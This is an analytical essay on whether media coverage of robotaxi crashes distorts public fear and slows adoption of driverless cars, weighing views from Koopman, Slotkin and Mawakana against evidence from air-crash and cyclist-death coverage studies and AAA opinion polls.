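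Companies would like the public to apply a *positive risk balance*, the standard that a driverless fleet should cause less harm overall than human drivers would. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman regards this as a minimum and doubts that it will ever decide what the public thinks. He expects people to ask after each dramatic crash whether a human driver, and specifically they themselves, would have avoided it. Most people think they drive better than average, they do not have to prove their answer, and hindsight makes every crash look avoidable. Koopman writes that the company loses if the reader thinks "I would never have made that mistake".

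He does not much like this test, and an engineer could object that it gives a car no credit for the crashes it prevents. But he thinks the industry encouraged it by repeating that its cars are safer than human drivers. The public heard that claim without the statistical qualifications and now judges each reported crash by it. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 failed the test badly, because hardly any human driver would have set off again after running someone over.

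Koopman takes the idea to an extreme by imagining driverless cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, so that American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 40. All 40 deaths are horrific, and each involves behavior that would look like deliberate killing if a human were driving. He asks whether the public would accept those cars. Koopman thinks this outcome is unlikely and allows that the benefit might still justify the cars. But he argues that a company whose only defence was the lower death toll would struggle to defend itself when people saw photographs of the crashes.

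This is a plausible prediction of how the public would react, but a weak reason to think the public would be right, because turning those cars away would mean 39,960 more deaths a year in order to prevent 40 gruesome ones. Nobody would face a higher risk than before, since even if all 40 victims belonged to one group, such as children on foot, that group would still be safer than it is today. The only remaining objection is horror at the manner of the deaths. That horror is a real harm, but surely avoiding it is not worth a thousand times as many lives. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warned that vivid thought experiments about cars choosing whom to kill could make people overestimate the danger. Koopman's example of 40 deaths could easily have the same effect.

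His other essay contains a better example. Deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Children at these crossings would be in far more danger than before, since only 7,522 pedestrians of all ages died on American roads in 2022. A parent could object to those cars without misunderstanding the statistics, because the risk to their own child would have risen.

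Koopman calls patterns like this *risk hot spots*, groups of incidents that share a recognisable feature. He gives a milder case in which robotaxi passengers never die but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise to about 22,600, but the national total would still fall by more than 40%. Someone who can't afford robotaxis would have every reason to complain. Koopman points out that the companies accept this reasoning when it suits them. By boasting that their cars never drive drunk, they treat drunk driving as a hot spot of human drivers instead of one more item in the total.

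In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, the psychologist Bonnefon raises a related problem with relying on total deaths. Suppose human drivers would kill seven people over a certain distance and driverless cars kill five. Some of those five might have survived if they had been driving themselves. Bonnefon still thinks it is morally acceptable, even imperative, to use the cars to save lives, and he believes a consensus is forming around that view. But if people travel twice as far because they no longer have to do the driving, the five deaths become ten, so more people die than before even though each mile is safer.

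Another reason to pay attention to single crashes is that the death rate of driverless cars is still unknown. In Koopman's thought experiment the annual total is certain, so one more ghastly crash adds no information about it. On real roads, a crash that no human driver would have had may be the first evidence of a fault shared by every car running the same software, whereas a drunk driver's crash reveals little about other drivers. Judging the cars crash by crash is therefore most reasonable when data are scarcest, so it makes more sense for deaths than for minor injuries, and it will make less sense as the cars drive more miles.

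Even so, the method has a bias that gets worse as cars improve. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance. A driverless fleet avoids 90 of them but adds 5 that no attentive person would have had, for a total of 15. A reader who applies Koopman's test excuses 10, condemns 5 and never hears about the 90. Now suppose new software prevents 9 of the 10 excusable crashes and none of the others. Of the 6 that remain, 5 look inexcusable, so that share has risen from a third to five sixths even though the cars are much safer.

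This could make the weaker claim true even if newspapers choose their stories the same way as before. If people react only to inexcusable crashes, their fear will stay the same while the danger falls from 15 crashes to 6. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because the number of inexcusable crashes has not gone up.

Koopman wants companies to rely on transparency, accountability and responsible behaviour while the technology is immature, instead of staking everything on the claim that they save lives. Every operator will eventually have a severe crash that it can't blame on someone else, and a company that has promised only better statistics will have no other defence. He also wants safety judged by several separate standards instead of one total. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that existing definitions of safety assume a human supervisor and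 need revising. In another paper, they list six requirements that a driverless car must meet together. These include achieving a positive risk balance, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not driving in a way that would count as negligent.

Koopman would accept imperfect self-driving cars. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, which means looking for a solution that is good enough on every requirement instead of the best possible on one. Once a fleet is no worse than human drivers overall, he sees no reason to hold it back while its average improves further. But good performance on one requirement can't make up for failure on another, so a fleet that halved deaths but ran red lights without good reason would be unacceptable.

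Koopman and Slotkin do disagree on this point. Koopman concedes that "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" might be saved at first under his rules, but he thinks the rules are worthwhile because public acceptance has to begin there. Slotkin would want to know how many fewer. He also responds to the hot spots by pointing out that when Waymo's cars were found passing stopped school buses, the company could correct every car with a software update, while human drivers do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year and can't be updated. This is a good answer as long as the update works, but a bad update would reach every car just as quickly.

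They agree more on what companies should do. Slotkin describes how the University of Michigan's health system stopped fighting every malpractice claim in 2001 and began to admit its errors, explain them and offer compensation. A 2010 study found that new claims and lawsuits fell, although many people had expected lawsuits to surge. This gives some support to Koopman's advice, but it comes from a single hospital system and concerns patients who received an explanation in person, unlike people who see a crash on the news.

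### Society will adapt

Mawakana gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in October 2025, at a technology conference in San Francisco. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, asked her to imagine that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but that a Waymo had been directly involved in a fatal crash. Korosec asked whether society would accept a death "potentially caused by a robot". Mawakana replied, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*.

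She attached conditions to that answer. Society has to set a high enough safety standard and hold companies to it. Companies have to publish their records, as Waymo does, and in her view those that don't are not doing what they must to "earn the right to make the roads safer". They also have to be honest that the technology is "not perfection". She said people at Waymo talk about a fatal crash as something that will happen, and they plan for it. She added that the company often slows its expansion to deal with problems, such as cars blocking emergency vehicles.

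Many people saw this as a headline about a company expecting society to accept one of its cars killing someone. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready* called it "strikingly mask-off utilitarian discourse", but found it hard to fault the logic that if the cars are safer than the average driver, using them widely will do more good than harm, even with an occasional accident. Its more serious objection was that nobody yet knows whether society will agree, especially as other companies' records are much spottier than Waymo's.

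In a LinkedIn post that Zipper quotes, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, objected to calling a car safe without disclosing how much "human babysitting" it gets from remote staff. Waymo replied that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its remote assistance and found that it met industry standards. But an audit of procedures doesn't show the public how often the staff have to step in, and Mawakana's own condition of openness seems to require Waymo to disclose that number.

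She has a stake in being right, so it matters whether people without one agree. The security researcher Bruce Schneier partly does. In the December 2025 post that discussed Slotkin's trial analogy, he noted that people treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a human driver, and thought this "likely to change" as they gain experience with accidents involving AI. He gave no timetable or further argument. *When will we trust self driving cars*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that trust could flourish if regulators make sure that driverless cars are easy to identify, behave consistently and act to reduce the risk from human error. It also describes the public's present fears as "not unfounded".

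Slotkin makes the fullest argument, which he bases on history. He thinks every major car-safety technology has gone through resistance and then peak anxiety before people took it for granted. Many Americans once opposed seat belts as government overreach. Drivers distrusted anti-lock brakes because the pedal felt wrong. Early airbags injured and sometimes killed people in low-speed crashes, often children and small adults, yet nearly every car now has them. His argument suggests that he and Mawakana both expect people to accept self-driving cars eventually, and that he is mainly worried about the years before they do.

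His examples show that acceptance is possible but not that it is inevitable. Most are technologies that survived, and a list like that will always make survival look normal. One exception is a device that regulators required in 1974, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It worked, but a heavy bag of groceries on the seat could trigger it, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Two driverless-car programmes, Uber's and Cruise's, have already closed after bad crashes. Society may therefore eventually accept the technology but reject particular products.

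Airbags also became safer while people were getting used to them. Regulators let manufacturers reduce the force of the bags, most new cars had the gentler design by 1998, and later systems adjusted to the occupant's size and position. Parents who worried about airbags had been right about the danger, and engineers removed much of it. If adaptation works this way, public alarm is part of it, because it gives companies and regulators a reason to fix the fault. A campaign to persuade people that they had nothing to fear might have kept the old airbags in use for longer.

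Acceptance can also depend on someone defending a change while its early results look bad. After New York began redesigning its intersections in 2014, total crashes and injuries rose at first, while deaths fell. Oslo and Helsinki spent years slowing traffic and rebuilding streets, and in 2019 neither city recorded a pedestrian or cyclist death. Slotkin credits officials who publicly defended the redesigns until the results came in. Victor told him that the driverless industry has nobody who can do the same. A company defending its own product is much less credible than a city government, which is a good reason to take Mawakana's call for outside standards seriously.

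Her prediction is also limited by the question she was answering. Korosec asked her to assume that robotaxis had already reduced road deaths. Nobody can show that yet, so the first death that a Waymo clearly causes may well come before that condition is met. "Accept" is vague too, since it could mean that regulators let the company keep operating, that passengers keep booking rides, or that people stop being afraid. Regulators could let the company keep operating while people are still afraid, and a company could do very well in a city where half the residents would never get into its cars.

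Familiarity may not bring acceptance if crashes become very rare. People are used to deaths caused by human drivers partly because they happen every day. They would get used to robotaxi crashes in the same way only if growing fleets made such crashes ordinary. If a fleet almost never killed anyone, each death could shock people as an airliner crash does now. They might still ride, since plane crashes shock even people who fly every year. This suggests that fear and use have to be measured separately. Koopman thinks the public might become more forgiving of single crashes if the cars were shown beyond reasonable doubt to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers. The news-salience effect would make that less likely.

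### Where the views part

Four questions separate these positions, and evidence can help with all of them.

One question is whether coverage grows as accidents become rarer. Slotkin's argument requires only a mismatch between attention and harm, which clearly exists already. Koopman predicts a growing number of frightening headlines if robotaxis are merely twice as safe as human drivers and the fleet keeps expanding, but that prediction is about the number of crashes, not the attention each one gets. If Schneier is right about familiarity, the attention comes more from novelty than from rarity.

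The next question is whether coverage changes what people do. If people tell pollsters they are afraid but ride anyway, their fear would cause few deaths, and Slotkin's argument would be much weaker. Koopman's test would still describe how people talk about crashes, but it wouldn't predict whether robotaxis succeed. But fear could also affect robotaxis through politics and the courts. Quartz's *The guide psychologists gave carmakers* describes a warning that public overreaction could push politicians into "suffocating restrictions" and lead courts and juries to impose ruinous liability. Legislators could have more effect than passengers, even if only a few of them were alarmed. The psychologists advised preparing people for an occasional accident.

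Whether it is wrong to hold machines to a stricter standard is partly a question of values, so experiments can't settle it completely. The disagreement narrows when we consider why people are strict. People who are strict because they overrate their own driving are making a mistake, and Koopman would agree. But if the cars do endanger pedestrians more than human drivers do, being strict for that reason is not a mistake, and Slotkin would have little ground for complaint. Even people who want a stricter standard differ about how strict it should be. A July 2026 headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* called the human benchmark "way-too-low", while Mawakana asked for a bar that was "high enough" without saying where it should be.

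The last question is how long any delay lasts. Mawakana can be right that society will adapt and Slotkin right that fear does harm, because adaptation takes time and people die in the meantime. If driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year once they were in wide use, a one-year delay would mean 10,000 more deaths and a ten-year delay 100,000. Bonnefon cites calculations that allowing the cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver would save the most lives in the long run. But he also notes that cars that are only slightly safer would still have many accidents, and news of those accidents could turn the public against them. Releasing the cars early might then delay their wide use even longer.

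## Whether coverage grows as accidents become rarer

Commercial flying has become much safer in recent decades, and newspaper archives go back far enough to show how crash coverage changed over that time. In the Netherlands, crash coverage took up a growing share of the news, as the stronger claim predicts. It is harder to show that this happened *because* crashes had become rarer. Coverage of cyclist deaths in London followed a similar pattern for what seem to be other reasons, and there are too few data on driverless cars to show a trend in coverage per crash.

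### Air crashes

The closest test comes from van der Meer and colleagues, who searched four national Dutch newspapers from 1991 to 2015 and found 9,443 articles that mentioned civilian plane crashes. Because the newspapers published more articles in some years than in others, the researchers measured crash coverage as a share of all articles, which totaled about 3.46 million. On average, one article in 367 mentioned an air crash. They compared the yearly share with the number of commercial crashes recorded by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator.

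The share rose over the period (trend coefficient 0.60), while crashes fell (−0.93). These coefficients appear to be standardised, so they measure how closely each series follows a straight line over time, not how steep the line is. Their squares give the proportion of the yearly variation that the trend accounts for, about 36% for coverage and 86% for crashes. Crashes therefore fell fairly steadily, while coverage rose with big swings from year to year. Total deaths and the number of crashes in Europe also fell, so neither can explain why newspapers wrote more.

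Coverage per crash must have grown more than enough to offset the fall in crashes. If rarity caused all of that growth, the coverage elasticity was above 1, as the stronger claim requires, though the coefficients don't show by how much.

One event near the end of the series makes the trend less convincing. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine with 298 people aboard, about two-thirds of them Dutch, and coverage spiked that year, which pulls the trend line upward. MH17 is also a poor example of a rare accident, because better engineering doesn't prevent missile attacks. The researchers acknowledge that it may be an outlier, but they did not report the trend without it.

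They also don't think rarity is the main explanation. They credit *mediatization*, the growing influence of the media and their habits on society, which in newsrooms means more conflict, emotion and personal stories to attract an audience. To look for it, they used software to sort the articles by theme. The dominant theme was technical safety in the 1990s (96% of articles), victims in 2000–2010 (88%) and political conflict in 2011–2015 (91%). But the words behind that last theme include "rebels" and "tribunal", so it may largely reflect MH17. The researchers concede that the method didn't reveal clear trends in the themes, so their explanation is about as uncertain as the one based on rarity.

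If a change in journalism caused the growth in coverage of air crashes, coverage would have grown even if crashes had remained as common as before. A driverless car company can't expect that change to reverse when its cars become familiar or its crashes become frequent.

The Dutch study also tested whether people flew less when newspapers wrote more about crashes. The researchers predicted the number of passengers leaving the Netherlands each month from earlier months and the season, and checked whether crash coverage or the number of crashes improved the prediction. Passenger numbers were lower in months with more coverage (p = 0.01), while the number of crashes made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was small, about 25,500 fewer passengers in a month with twice the average coverage, out of a monthly total in the millions.

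Coverage in one month did not predict passenger numbers in the next. That is odd if news puts people off flying, since many people book well ahead and some of the effect should be delayed. The researchers rightly point out that a fall in passengers is unlikely to cause crash news, but a terrorist attack or a war could both increase coverage and reduce passenger numbers. The finding is suggestive, and it comes from one small country.

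Two of the same researchers, van der Meer and Kroon, did find a delayed effect in a US study with Rens Vliegenthart, *Do news media kill?* (2022). Between 1996 and 2017, more coverage of air accidents was followed by relatively more road traffic and more fatal road accidents in subsequent months. They suggest that people who read about plane crashes choose to drive, which is far more dangerous. If so, news about a rare accident can lead to deaths by making a safer way to travel look worse than the alternative. A reader who avoids robotaxis after a crash and drives instead would be making the same mistake, if the robotaxi is safer.

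American coverage of air accidents grew over those years, but so did coverage of road accidents, which counts against rarity as the whole explanation. Road travel also became safer, so rarity might still explain some of the increase, but road deaths were never rare, at about 100 Americans a day throughout the period. A change in journalism would explain both increases more simply.

Air crashes have long received far more media attention per death than road accidents. According to a book chapter from Brookings (2016), 842 people died in motor vehicle accidents in the same week of July 1996 that TWA flight 800 exploded off New York and killed 230. The national media covered none of the road accidents, while the air crash became the top press story of the year. But a large gap in coverage between two kinds of accident doesn't show that the gap widens as one of them becomes rarer.

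### Cyclists in London

A study of cyclist deaths shows how easily a rise in coverage could be attributed to rarity when it has another cause. In *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012*, Macmillan, Roberts and colleagues (2016) matched police records of deaths with articles in the *Evening Standard*, London's largest local newspaper. They did the same for motorcyclists as a comparison.

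| Years | Cyclist deaths | Share covered | Motorcyclist deaths | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | 51 | 6% | 109 | 3% |
| 1995–1997 | 47 | 6% | 91 | 1% |
| 1998–2000 | 36 | 11% | 143 | 1% |
| 2001–2003 | 60 | 5% | 201 | 1% |
| 2004–2006 | 48 | 31% | 134 | 14% |
| 2007–2009 | 43 | 74% | 130 | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 40 | 78% | 85 | 5% |

The number of cycle trips almost doubled over the period, so the risk per trip fell by more than half. The chance that the newspaper covered a given death rose 13-fold. Putting these changes into the coverage formula gives an elasticity of around 3, far more than the stronger claim requires.

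That figure isn't good evidence that rarity increases coverage. Editors see deaths, not the risk per trip, and there were nearly as many deaths at the end as at the beginning. Most of the change came after 2003, when cycling was growing fastest and promoting it had become an important goal for the city's politicians. Macmillan and colleagues think that cyclist deaths became newsworthy because cycling was becoming more common. Motorcycling didn't grow in the same way, and the newspaper never covered motorcyclist deaths to the same extent, which supports this explanation. When motorcyclist deaths fell from 130 to 85 at the end of the period, the newspaper covered a smaller share of them.

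Some of the extra coverage was also campaign journalism. The share of headlines that called for safer cycling or criticised the roads rose from 1 in 14 before 2004 to 30 in 84 afterwards, and eight of those killed were each the subject of 10 to 31 articles. Such articles may discourage people from cycling, but they may also persuade a city to build safer junctions.

Like London's bicycles, robotaxis are a fast-growing way to travel that politicians argue about, so coverage per crash could rise as the fleet expands even if rarity has no effect. Fading novelty would reduce coverage at the same time, so the overall trend alone wouldn't show how strong either effect was.

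Macmillan and colleagues' comparison of cities better supports the idea that rarer deaths are more likely to be reported. Local newspapers reported 13 of 16 cyclist deaths in Birmingham and every one in Bristol (11) and Cambridge (13), over periods of roughly 15 to 21 years. Each of these cities had about one such death a year. London had about 15 a year, and its newspaper did not report most of them until the mid-2000s. The number of deaths is a plausible reason for the difference, though the smaller cities may simply have had less other news.

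The effect also reaches a limit in these cities, because a newspaper that already covers every death can't cover a larger share. Macmillan and colleagues call this limit the saturation point.

### Comparing causes of death

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with coverage in two American newspapers and found that the newspapers gave far more attention to murders and accidents than to diseases that killed many more people. Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, found essentially no relationship between how many people a hazard killed and how many stories it got. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, ranked causes such as tobacco and firearms by deaths and by media attention, and found a correlation of −0.02 between the two rankings.

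If total coverage is unrelated to deaths, a cause that kills twice as many people gets half as much coverage per death, which would be an elasticity of 1 in the coverage formula. *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (Bomlitz and Brezis, 2008) found an inverse relationship between total coverage and deaths, which would put the elasticity above 1. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans. But SARS was a new disease that year, so novelty could explain its coverage at least as well as rarity.

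Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths but 2.8% of the *Times* coverage, and accidents for 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of the coverage. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the ratio was more than 18,000. If two causes in the table differ only in rarity, comparing them gives a rough estimate of how coverage changes with the number of deaths (the coverage elasticity).

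| More common cause | Rarer cause | Times as many deaths from the common cause | Times as much coverage per death for the rarer cause | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Cancer | 1.07 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Heart disease | Accidents | 3.7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Accidents | Homicide | about 8 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Homicide | Terrorism | about 1,500 | 420 | 0.8 |
| Heart disease | Terrorism | about 43,000 | 190,000 | 1.1 |

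The estimates range from 0.8 to 6.3, so no single elasticity fits them. The highest comes from comparing heart disease with cancer, which are almost equally common and differ in coverage for some other reason. Murder and terrorism may also attract coverage for reasons besides rarity, because murder has a culprit and often a trial, and terrorism is meant to attract attention. Kidney and liver disease kill far fewer people than heart disease but also get less than their share of coverage, so rarity alone is not enough to bring disproportionate coverage.

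The terrorism counts also include articles about prevention and about terrorism in conflicts, according to a methods note with the same title (Acisu, 2025). The 16 deaths are American, but much of the coverage in 2023 must have been about the Hamas attack on Israel and the war that followed. Terrorism therefore looks much more over-reported, per American death, than it would if the articles were only about attacks in the United States. These numbers are good evidence that newspapers don't allocate space by death toll, but they can't show how coverage of one kind of accident would change if it became ten times rarer.

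Following the same causes over time is more informative. Isch's *Death in the news* uses monthly data on deaths from 14 risks in the United States from 1999 to 2020, along with articles from major newspapers, which numbered 823,406 according to Penn Engineering's *How the Media Distorts Perceptions on Chronic Disease Risks*. Changes in deaths and changes in coverage were related, but deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. An elasticity near 1 would produce this weak relationship because total coverage would barely respond to deaths. An elasticity of 0 would also produce it if elections, celebrity illnesses and court cases caused most of the changes in coverage.

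Singer and Endreny also found that the hazards with the most stories in 1960 tended to have the most in 1984. Coverage seemed to depend on the kind of hazard, and especially on whether it could kill five or more people at once. An air crash can kill that many, but a robotaxi crash rarely could. Kahl expects driverless car crashes to be covered the way air crashes are, but they may get less attention than that once the cars are no longer new.

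Coverage of fatal car crashes also varies widely. Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*, checked 12,987 fatal crashes in Japan between 2016 and 2020 against articles in the country's two best-selling newspapers. *Yomiuri* reported 45% of them and *Asahi* 22%, so ordinary road deaths can get more coverage than they do in American national news. When a driver aged 30 to 69 was at fault, *Yomiuri* covered 35% of the crashes with one death, 62% of those with two and 82% of those with three or more.

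Rarer types of crash did not reliably get more coverage. *Yomiuri* covered 42 of the 46 collisions between cars and trains, but only 14% of the 1,087 crashes in which a car hit a motorcyclist, compared with 34% of the 5,141 in which a car hit a pedestrian. Both newspapers covered a smaller share of crashes caused by drivers aged 70 or over, whom many Japanese people consider dangerous, than of crashes caused by other drivers. The researchers had suspected that newspapers gave the older drivers' crashes too much coverage. It is more plausible that robotaxi crashes get disproportionate coverage, but this should be checked with the same sort of count.

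### Driverless cars in the news

The closest thing to such a count uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn from news reports. It contained 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the collisions that companies testing self-driving cars must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. From January 2019, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state.

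The monthly numbers in the two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news reports raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which could still be chance. Abraham and colleagues also looked for months in which each series shifted to a new level. They found five shifts in the official collisions and three in the news-based incidents, and only two coincided.

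Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more miles, so incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that more driving, not greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents, but the decline in the rate could easily have been chance (p = 0.27).

None of this shows whether coverage per crash is rising. The low correlation shows only that the news is a poor guide to how many crashes happen in a month. The two sources also count different events, because the database includes events outside California and Teslas on driver assistance, both of which the state's collision reports leave out. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 41 Tesla crashes just among the incidents in which a large technology company both built and deployed the system and its users were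 harmed. Teslas may therefore make up a large part of the autonomous-vehicle incidents.

The 75 incidents have 565 articles in the database, or about 7.5 each, but Richards and colleagues explain that the number for each incident depends heavily on the people who submit the articles. One frequent contributor said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. A crash with 20 articles therefore didn't necessarily get more press than one with five.

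No study seems to have compared the number of stories about robotaxi crashes with the number about human-driven crashes of the same severity, in the same city and year. Crashes that involve both kinds of car would be especially useful. In Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and then a Waymo. The Dallas crash in August, whose CBS headline named Waymo, was similar. If the robotaxi was incidental to a crash, researchers could compare the coverage with that of a similar crash with no robotaxi nearby. Any extra stories would then be due to the robotaxi's presence, not its driving. Repeating this comparison over several years would show whether the extra attention fades.

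The death of a cat suggests that the extra attention can be large. Human drivers often kill cats, and hardly any of those deaths make the news. In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a corner-shop cat well known in the neighbourhood. Residents built a shrine, the story spread far beyond California, and a member of the city's governing board called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars.

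No crash rate discussed so far would count KitKat's death, since no person was hurt. If serious robotaxi crashes remain rare, reporters may give more space to harms like this one, just as people in the Levari experiments widened their idea of a threat when clear threats disappeared. But KitKat had a name, photographs and a following, which few victims of minor accidents have. We can't tell from this one case whether reporters covered the death because serious crashes are rare, because self-driving cars are new or because people were fond of the cat.

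### How much room coverage has to grow

Once a newspaper covers every fatal crash, greater rarity can't raise the share it covers any further. If fatal crashes fell by 90% while people drove the same number of miles, a newspaper that used to cover 45% of them, as *Yomiuri* did, might now cover all of them. Its coverage per crash would rise by a factor of 2.2, an elasticity of about 0.35, but its total coverage would fall to 22% of its old level. A newspaper that used to cover only 5% could increase its coverage per crash 20-fold, which would double its total coverage.

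If crashes become ten times rarer and each story stays the same length, total coverage can rise only if the newspaper originally covered fewer than one crash in ten. American national news covers a far smaller share of ordinary car crashes than that, so each road death could get much more coverage in a country where road deaths are rare. Fatal robotaxi crashes already make the news, so making them even rarer would probably reduce their total coverage unless each story got much bigger. Coverage of minor incidents could grow more, because reporters ignore most of them today.

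Stories may not last much longer either. *Dynamics and biases of online attention* (2016) reports that reading and editing of Wikipedia articles about air crashes faded within about a week, and that the number of deaths didn't affect how fast. Newspapers may return to a crash when an investigation ends or a trial begins, but they can't rely on readers to stay interested in between.

The evidence on coverage supports the weaker claim fairly well. Dutch newspapers didn't cut their coverage of air crashes as crashes declined, London's newspaper didn't cut its coverage of cycling accidents as cycling became safer, and Isch found that coverage generally has little relation to the number of deaths. It would be surprising if news about robotaxi crashes fell as fast as the crash rate. The main exception is a place where reporters already cover every serious crash, since coverage there could fall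 at the same rate as crashes.

Total coverage of air crashes in the Netherlands and of cyclist deaths in London rose while these accidents became less likely. But MH17 and changes in journalism may explain much of the Dutch increase, and rarity probably doesn't explain London's. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern for driverless cars, where the number of incidents in the news stayed flat as mileage grew.

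The stronger claim also requires perceived danger to rise, and heavier coverage may not be enough for that. The Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) describes work by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur that challenges the older finding that people overestimate how common such deaths are. Dramatic deaths did get disproportionate coverage, but deaths among the people around them influenced participants' risk judgments more. Almost nobody knows anyone who has died in a crash with a robotaxi. That could make the danger seem remote, but it also leaves most people with little besides the news to judge it by.

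## Whether crash news changes attitudes and use

American drivers became more afraid of self-driving cars soon after two well-known crashes in 2018. Beyond that episode, there is less evidence that crash news causes lasting fear than people often assume, and even less that it stops people from riding in robotaxis. Most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, but few have had the chance to try one. Most of those who have would be comfortable riding alone.

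### The 2018 crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. In early 2017, 78% were afraid to ride in one, the same share as a year before, according to Fortune (2017). The share fell to 63% by December. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a driver died in California in a Tesla Model X. When AAA asked again in April, 73% were afraid, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reports that the rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

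The polling company Morning Consult found a similar change in 2018. The share of people who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% before the Uber crash to 50% after it. This question measures perceived danger more directly than AAA's, because people can be afraid to ride in a self-driving car without thinking it more dangerous than one driven by a human. AAA's December survey reached 1,004 adults by telephone, according to Fortune (2018), which gives a margin of error of about three points. Two pollsters asking different questions are unlikely to have found rises of 10 points (AAA) and 14 points (Morning Consult) by chance.

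Before-and-after polls can show that opinion changed, but not why. Everyone in the country could have heard about the crashes, so there was no comparison group. Fear had also fallen by 15 points in AAA's polls during 2017, without any obvious good news to explain it. If December's figure was unusually low by chance, the next one would probably have been higher even without a crash. The crashes probably increased fear, since the timing fits both polls, but the ten-point rise may overstate their effect.

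Neither car that crashed was driverless, so if the crashes did make people afraid of driverless cars, accidents involving one kind of product damaged the reputation of another.

The increase in fear lasted into 2019, when AAA found 71% of drivers still afraid and again blamed high-profile incidents, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to AAA, runs a separate national survey. Its *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* (2022) found that attitudes changed only marginally over those years. The Foundation usually surveys people in July or August, so its 2018 answers probably came after the crashes, and there was no large recovery afterwards. This does not seem to fit the "temporary rise" in fear that Tversky and Kahneman described in people who pass an overturned car, unless later incidents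 kept renewing the fear.

### Why the long trend misleads

AAA's later figures seem to show fear falling to 54% in 2021 and then rising to 68% in 2023, but part of that pattern comes from a change in AAA's survey method. AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* notes that the figures are comparable only from 2021.

In early 2017 only 4% of drivers were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). By 2020, 28% said they didn't know how they felt, and in 2021 the figure was 32%, according to the Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021). The increase may have come about because AAA started to offer "unsure" as an answer, or made it easier to choose online than it had been by telephone. Either change would lower the share who say they are afraid, even if nobody felt differently.

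The last column of the table allows for this by leaving out undecided respondents. It uses the later figures in Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says* and InsideEVs' figures for 2025.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car | Afraid, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| 2020 | about 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
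| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | about 23% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

When undecided people are excluded, the apparent 23-point drop between 2017 and 2022 almost disappears, because about four in five of the remaining people were afraid in both years. This adjustment assumes that undecided people would otherwise have split the same way as everyone else. That may be wrong, but it is safer than treating the raw numbers as one series.

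The jump in 2023 is harder to dismiss because AAA considers the years since 2021 comparable. ITS Digest's *AAA* (2023) reported it in April, six months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco, so that crash can't have caused it. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, pointed to high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If he is right, driver assistance again damaged the reputation of driverless cars, but AAA didn't test his explanation.

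AAA's surveys show no second jump in fear after the Cruise crash. The share of drivers who were afraid was 68% before the crash and 66% in the next survey, held from 11 to 16 January 2024, about three months after it. This suggests that a single notorious robotaxi accident doesn't reliably make the country more afraid, though any effect may have faded by then, been too small for the survey to detect, or been offset by something else. Fear was already high, which left fewer people to frighten, but a third of drivers were still unsure or trusting.

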